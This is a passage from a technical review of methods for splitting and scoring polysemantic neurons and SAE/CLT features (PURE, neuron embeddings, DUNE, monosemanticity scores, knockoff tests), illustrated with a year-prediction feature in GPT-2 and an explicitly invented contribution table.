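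The method separated one unit's images of printed letters from its images of orcas, and another unit's images of badgers from its images of hot dogs. Dreyer and colleagues judged the groups using CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors so that similar images lie close together. By this measure, grouping by contributions worked better than grouping by the activations of the unit's whole layer, which also reflect parts of the image that don't affect the unit. But the researcher has to choose the number of groups, k. With k = 2, the method separated the meanings of three-meaning units poorly and also split clean units in two.

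Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, worked on the neurons of GPT-2 small. A neuron embedding multiplies each coordinate of the MLP's input by the neuron's weight for that coordinate:

embedding = (w₁h₁, w₂h₂, …, w₇₆₈h₇₆₈)

For each neuron, Foote collected up to 100 texts that produced at least 75% of its maximum activation. A hierarchical clustering algorithm then started with every text in its own group and kept merging the closest groups until they were more than 0.5 apart in cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The 0.5 threshold determines the number of groups.

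The weighting made the groups clearly tighter and further apart. With the plain MLP inputs, the median distance was 0.31 within groups and 0.63 between them. With neuron embeddings, it was 0.21 within groups and 0.73 between them. One neuron in layer 7 had six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, in a ratio of almost 50 to 1. Since Foote kept at most 100 texts per neuron, the rare behaviour presumably appeared in only about two of them, so it would need checking on more text.

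The method also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream and the neuron's weights together would not change the neuron's activation, but it would change the products wⱼhⱼ and might change the groups. Using features or neurons as the sources avoids this problem.

### Subunits that add up to the original

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn the groups into working parts of the network. In their main experiments, the units they split are the coordinates of an MLP's output in DINOv2, an image model. The algorithm has four steps:

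1. Find the inputs that activate the unit most, which can mean several hundred thousand image patches.
2. Compute the contributions wⱼqⱼ for each input, and scale every list of contributions to the same length so that only the mix of sources matters.
3. Group the lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and can leave ambiguous points out of every group.
4. Create one subunit per group and divide the original unit's incoming weights among the subunits.

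If a source contributes clearly more to some groups than to the rest, the subunits for those groups share its weight equally. Otherwise all K subunits receive wⱼ/K. In both cases the shares add up to the original weight:

wⱼ(1) + wⱼ(2) + … + wⱼ(K) = wⱼ

The bias is split in a similar way, so the subunits' values add up to the original unit's value on every input, including inputs not used in the clustering.

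On a 0-to-100 score for how alike a unit's top images are, DINOv2's original units got 36.2 and the subunits got 64.9. The model's accuracy at classifying images stayed at 84.3%. The best SAE on this score reached 56.9, and accuracy fell to 82.9% when its reconstructions replaced the original values.

The results for language models were weaker. In Gemma 3 270M, the subunits scored 75.9 on a test of how well short explanations predict a unit's activity. The original units scored 62.1, and the best SAE and transcoder scored 80.7. In another test, a model had to find the one text out of five that didn't belong, so guessing would score about 20%. The subunits scored 20.8% and the original units 20.3%. When only activations above 75% of each unit's maximum counted as active, the subunits scored 38.3%. The subunits therefore seem much cleaner at strong activations than at weak ones.

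| | Dreyer and colleagues (PURE) | Foote (neuron embeddings) | Bağcı and colleagues (DUNE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method clusters | Contributions from units in the layer below | Input coordinates times the neuron's weights | Contributions from units in the layer below, scaled to equal length |
| What sets the number of parts | The researcher's choice of k | A distance threshold | Density, with a minimum group size |
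| What it produces | Groups of inputs | Groups of inputs | Working subunits |
| What it preserves | The network is untouched | The network is untouched | The subunits add up exactly to the original unit |

HDBSCAN doesn't need a value for k, but the number of subunits still depends on its settings, so it isn't a count of meanings. A smaller minimum group size gives more groups, and Bağcı and colleagues adjusted their settings to get about as many subunits as the SAEs had features. One Gemma unit became 24 subunits, including ones for font styles, biological terms and the Middle East. It would probably have become fewer with a larger minimum group size.

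### Clustering the start years of a feature

The same approach could work on a year feature. In a CLT the sources are earlier features, and an attribution graph for each start year lists their contributions. This table gives invented contributions from four earlier features, A to D, to two year features. One merges two detectors, and the other responds to a single range of years.

| Year feature | Start year | A | B | C | D |
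|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 21 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Merger | 24 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Merger | 27 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Merger | 61 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Merger | 64 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Merger | 67 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Single range | 40 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Single range | 45 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Single range | 50 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Single range | 55 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Single range | 60 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
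| Single range | 65 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The merger's rows have cosine similarities of at least 0.92 within each decade. Between decades the similarity is zero, because no source contributes to both. This pattern favours the composite reading, though the two sets of sources could still be detecting one property in different ways.

The rows of the single-range feature form a chain. Neighbouring years have a similarity of 0.8 and years two steps apart have 0.4, but 40 and 65 share no sources. We would expect this if the start years lay on a curve and each source covered a short stretch of it, as the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. The feature has one condition, a start year from about 40 to 65, and different sources cover different parts of that range.

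A clustering algorithm may still split the chain. With k = 2, k-means cuts it between 50 and 55. The average distance is then 0.33 within the halves and 0.78 between them, so they look like two separate clusters. Hierarchical clustering with Foote's threshold could give three groups, because after it merges the years into three neighbouring pairs, each pair is 0.55 from the next. The researcher therefore has to check the whole table of similarities for intermediate years that connect the groups.

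Blank rows can make a single-range feature look like a merger. Suppose absorption has switched the feature off for 50 and 55. The remaining years, 40, 45, 60 and 65, form two groups with no sources in common. Computing the contributions for the blank years too would help, since the sources still contribute even when the total falls below zero. If 50 and 55 fill the space between the groups, the feature probably has one condition with a gap in it.

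Shared sources can cause the opposite mistake. The year prompts are identical except for one number, so some earlier features will contribute the same amount on every prompt. If one such feature added 10 to every row of the merger, the similarity between 21 and 61 would rise from 0 to 0.88, and the two triggers would look like one. Subtracting each source's average contribution over all start years, including the blank ones, would remove this constant.

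Doing these calculations for feature 451291 requires the weights of Goodfire's CLT. If the feature copies a GPT-2 neuron, a researcher could cluster that neuron's contributions instead.

### Clustering always returns clusters

The main objection to these methods is that a clustering algorithm will find groups whether or not the unit has several meanings. K-means with k = 2 always splits a unit into two groups. HDBSCAN can find a single group, in which case DUNE leaves the unit whole, but in one configuration DUNE split 673 of DINOv2's 768 units. Most of those units may be mixed, as superposition would predict, or DUNE may split units too readily.

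Researchers have three main ways to answer the objection, and the chain of start years shows the limits of each.

One test is whether the groups are stable. Bağcı and colleagues ran DUNE three times, and the resulting subunits were 91.7% similar on average, compared with 65.1% for retrained transcoders. But all three runs used the same data, and DUNE has no random starting point, so the only variation came from small numerical differences in the clustering software. A stricter test would use different texts each time. Even then, stable groups can be artificial, because k-means might cut a chain at the same place in every run.

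Comparing the groups with random ones is more informative. When Bağcı and colleagues divided each unit's weights at random, the subunits scored 35.7 for the similarity of their top images, no better than the original units. The improvement must come from the clustering and not from having more units. But this control doesn't show that the original unit had several meanings. Random halves of the six-year chain would have an average internal distance of 0.6, well above the 0.33 from the k-means cut. It would be better to compare the unit with features that follow one rule. If 451291 separates no more sharply than a feature that responds to a range of years, the groups aren't evidence of a merger.

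Researchers can also test the groups on inputs that weren't used to find them. DUNE's scores come from images that weren't in the clustering data, which rules out groups that fit only the original images. If the inputs are start years, a researcher could cluster every other year and then add the rest. The new years should fall between their neighbours in a chain, but in a merger they should join one of the two groups or leave the feature inactive.

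### The parts share one output profile

Splitting a feature by its sources separates the inputs that trigger it but doesn't divide its outputs. DUNE's subunits feed into a sum, which has the same effect on the rest of the network as the original unit. If someone split feature 451291 this way, every part would still raise 4 and 12 and lower 72 and 80, because the feature has only one output profile.

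For a ReLU feature, the parts also have to be added before the ReLU, because applying ReLU to each part separately can change the feature's activation. If one part is 3 and the other is −1, the original activation is 2, but separate ReLUs would give 3 + 0 = 3.

A researcher who wanted to know whether the triggers need different outputs could fit a new output vector for each group of start years. Let r(s) be the MLP's output after start year s minus everything the other features write. The vector that best fits group c, by least squares, is

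D_c = [sum of a(s) r(s)] / [sum of a(s)²]

where both sums run over the start years in the group. In a CLT, the researcher would do this for each layer the feature writes to. If all the groups gave nearly the same vector, one output would suit every trigger. If one group's vector mainly raised 12 and another's mainly raised years above 39, the feature's profile would look like a compromise between two outputs.

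Nobody seems to have tried this on a year feature. The new vectors would no longer reproduce the CLT exactly, and they could absorb errors unrelated to this feature. They would also differ between early and late start years if GPT-2 adjusts its outputs based on which answers are correct. A useful check would be to split a clean feature into groups covering the same start years and measure how much its vectors differ.

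### Scores based on labelled concepts

Instead of splitting a unit, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how far different concepts share the same units. They used texts with labels, such as parts of speech or news topics. For each concept, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation and computed

overlap = (units on every list) / (units on at least one list)

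For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in Gemma 2 2B's own hidden state and about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features. An SAE with 65,000 features had even less overlap. The measure is crude because a clean feature for something that nouns and verbs have in common would appear on both lists.

Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared how strongly a unit fires for each concept. Let fᵢ be the distribution of its activations on concept i, let M be the average of the k distributions, and let H be entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The separability score is

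S = √( [H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

The score is 0 if the unit responds to every concept in the same way and 1 if the distributions of its responses to different concepts don't overlap. On DBpedia, a set of texts in 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for Gemma's hidden state, 0.621 for the smaller SAE and 0.680 for the larger one.

A unit with a high score can still have more than one meaning. For example, a feature that activates at 2 for every war starting in the 1720s and at 5 for every war starting in the 1760s would have perfectly separable distributions for those decades, but it could still be a composite. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because they think a unit that responds differently to two concepts might still count as monosemantic. Under the definition of a composite feature used for 451291, it wouldn't count as monosemantic unless the two triggers shared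 a describable condition.

Separability is more useful for editing a model. Fereidouni and colleagues introduced a method that reduces an activation according to the probability p that it came from the unwanted concept:

new activation = (1 − p) × old activation

In 38 of 40 comparisons, the method targeted concepts more precisely in SAEs than in the models' own hidden states. When a composite feature's triggers produce different activation strengths, the method could weaken one trigger's effect while leaving the other's mostly intact.

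### Scores based on similar inputs

Composite features are hard to find using labels, because a second trigger may belong to a concept that nobody has labelled. Several scores avoid labels by measuring how similar the inputs that activate a unit are to one another. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) compares two such scores.

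The older one, the MonoSemanticity Score, uses a separate encoder model to turn each input into a vector, then averages the cosine similarity between inputs, giving more weight to inputs that activate the feature strongly. The score depends on the encoder. Two images typically have a cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, so CLIP makes every feature look cleaner.

Filus and Pokuciński's alternative uses the SAE itself. They describe input n by the set Bₙ of features whose activation on it is above that feature's average. The score for a feature is the average, over pairs of inputs in which it is active, of

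|Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ| / |Bᵢ ∪ Bⱼ|

or the number of active features that the two inputs share divided by the number active in either. They reason that a feature for bird wings should usually appear alongside features for beaks and feathers, while a mixed feature should appear in more varied company.

They trained 18 SAEs on each of three image models and removed the features most important for recognising a class, to test whether the scores predict anything useful. SAEs with higher average scores lost more accuracy on that class when only a few features were removed. With four features removed, this correlation for CLIP was 0.86 for the new score and 0.65 for the older one. For DINOv3 and BLIP2 (a model for images and text), the older score had a slightly higher correlation. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show that either score can pick out an individual composite feature.

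Foote also proposed scores based on the distances between a neuron's embeddings, such as their average or maximum. These scores would fail to distinguish the two invented year features, because the average distance is 0.62 for the merger and 0.60 for the single range, and the maximum is 1 for both.

Training a network to improve such a score can also have side effects. When Foote added a distance penalty to a small SAE for handwritten digits, the average distance fell from 0.21 to 0.08. But the share of features active on each image rose from 2.4% to 9.1%, and replacing the network's activations with the SAE's lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.5. Foote suspects the features became broader, so a lower distance doesn't necessarily mean a feature has become more specific.

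### Can a similarity score tell 12 from 72?

These scores would probably work poorly on prompts that contain years. "The war lasted from the year 1712 to 17" and the same sentence with 1772 differ in one number, so a general text encoder is likely to give them very similar vectors. A feature that fired after 12 and 72 for unrelated reasons would then look clean.

Filus and Pokuciński's score has the same weakness for a different reason. About 79 features are active on an average token in Goodfire's CLT. Suppose that 70 of them respond to the sentence and are the same in both prompts, while the other 9 depend on the year and are all different. The two prompts then score

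70 / (70 + 9 + 9) = 0.80

A war sentence and a butter recipe that shared only 5 of their 79 active features would score 0.03. The score would therefore detect a feature that mixed wars with butter, but it would hardly detect one that mixed two rules about years. It would also be poor for the "_6 + _9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which follows one rule in settings as different as citations and tables of measurements.

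Dreyer and colleagues found an error of this second kind in CLIP. One ResNet unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, including toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, so a score based on CLIP would count one visual property as two meanings.

Scores that use the model's own internal states aren't necessarily better. Bağcı and colleagues grouped inputs by DINOv2's raw activations, and the resulting features got 80.1 on the score that compares top images in DINOv2's own space, compared with 64.9 for DUNE. But a single concept predicted these features' activations on new images less well, with an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.34 for DUNE's subunits. The high score was partly due to forming the groups in the same space used to score them.

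Whether 12 and 72 are similar also depends on the feature. They should count as alike for a feature that detects even numbers or a last digit of 2, but as different for one that detects years above 39. Weighting the inputs by the feature's own weights, as Foote does, brings the comparison closer to what the feature uses. For years, a score that tests a stated rule is probably better, because a rule such as "above 39" distinguishes 12 from 72 however similar the sentences are. A researcher could choose the best single rule on some start years, use it to predict the feature's activation on others, and report the correlation.

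None of these similarity scores would detect the pockets of feature 451291, because they are computed only from inputs. The feature raises 12 and lowers 72 as predicted years, so a score for the pockets would have to be computed from its output profile. Which years count as similar there again depends on the rule someone has in mind.

### Testing for spurious features

When researchers score thousands of features, some will fit a pattern by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs to limit these false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature's activations that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the label. If the real feature predicts the label no better than its knockoff, the apparent connection may be due to chance.

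Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M and used them to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A logistic regression received both the real features and their knockoffs, and each feature's score was the difference in the size of their coefficients:

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

For a useless feature, positive and negative scores are equally likely, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are accidents. The method selects features whose score is at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

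(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, which should keep false discoveries to at most about 10% of the selected features on average, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The guarantee assumes that the researcher knows how the activations are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated them with a normal distribution, which is a poor match for features that are zero on most inputs.

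Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no information about sentiment, but this doesn't follow. The test limits only false discoveries, and it can miss an informative feature if other features carry the same information.

The word "real" in the title also has a narrow meaning. A composite feature that fired on both insults and butter could pass the test because insults predict negative reviews, while a clean feature for Polish surnames would probably fail. Passing therefore shows that a feature is associated with a label, not that it has one meaning or that the model uses it.

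Reversing the roles to test which of many candidate rules predict the activation of 451291 wouldn't work at q = 0.1. Selecting two unrelated rules would be evidence for the composite reading, but the formula's numerator is 1 even with no negative scores, so the method can't select anything unless at least ten rules pass together. A feature that combined two or three rules would never reach that number. Testing a few rules on new prompts is a better way to guard against chance.
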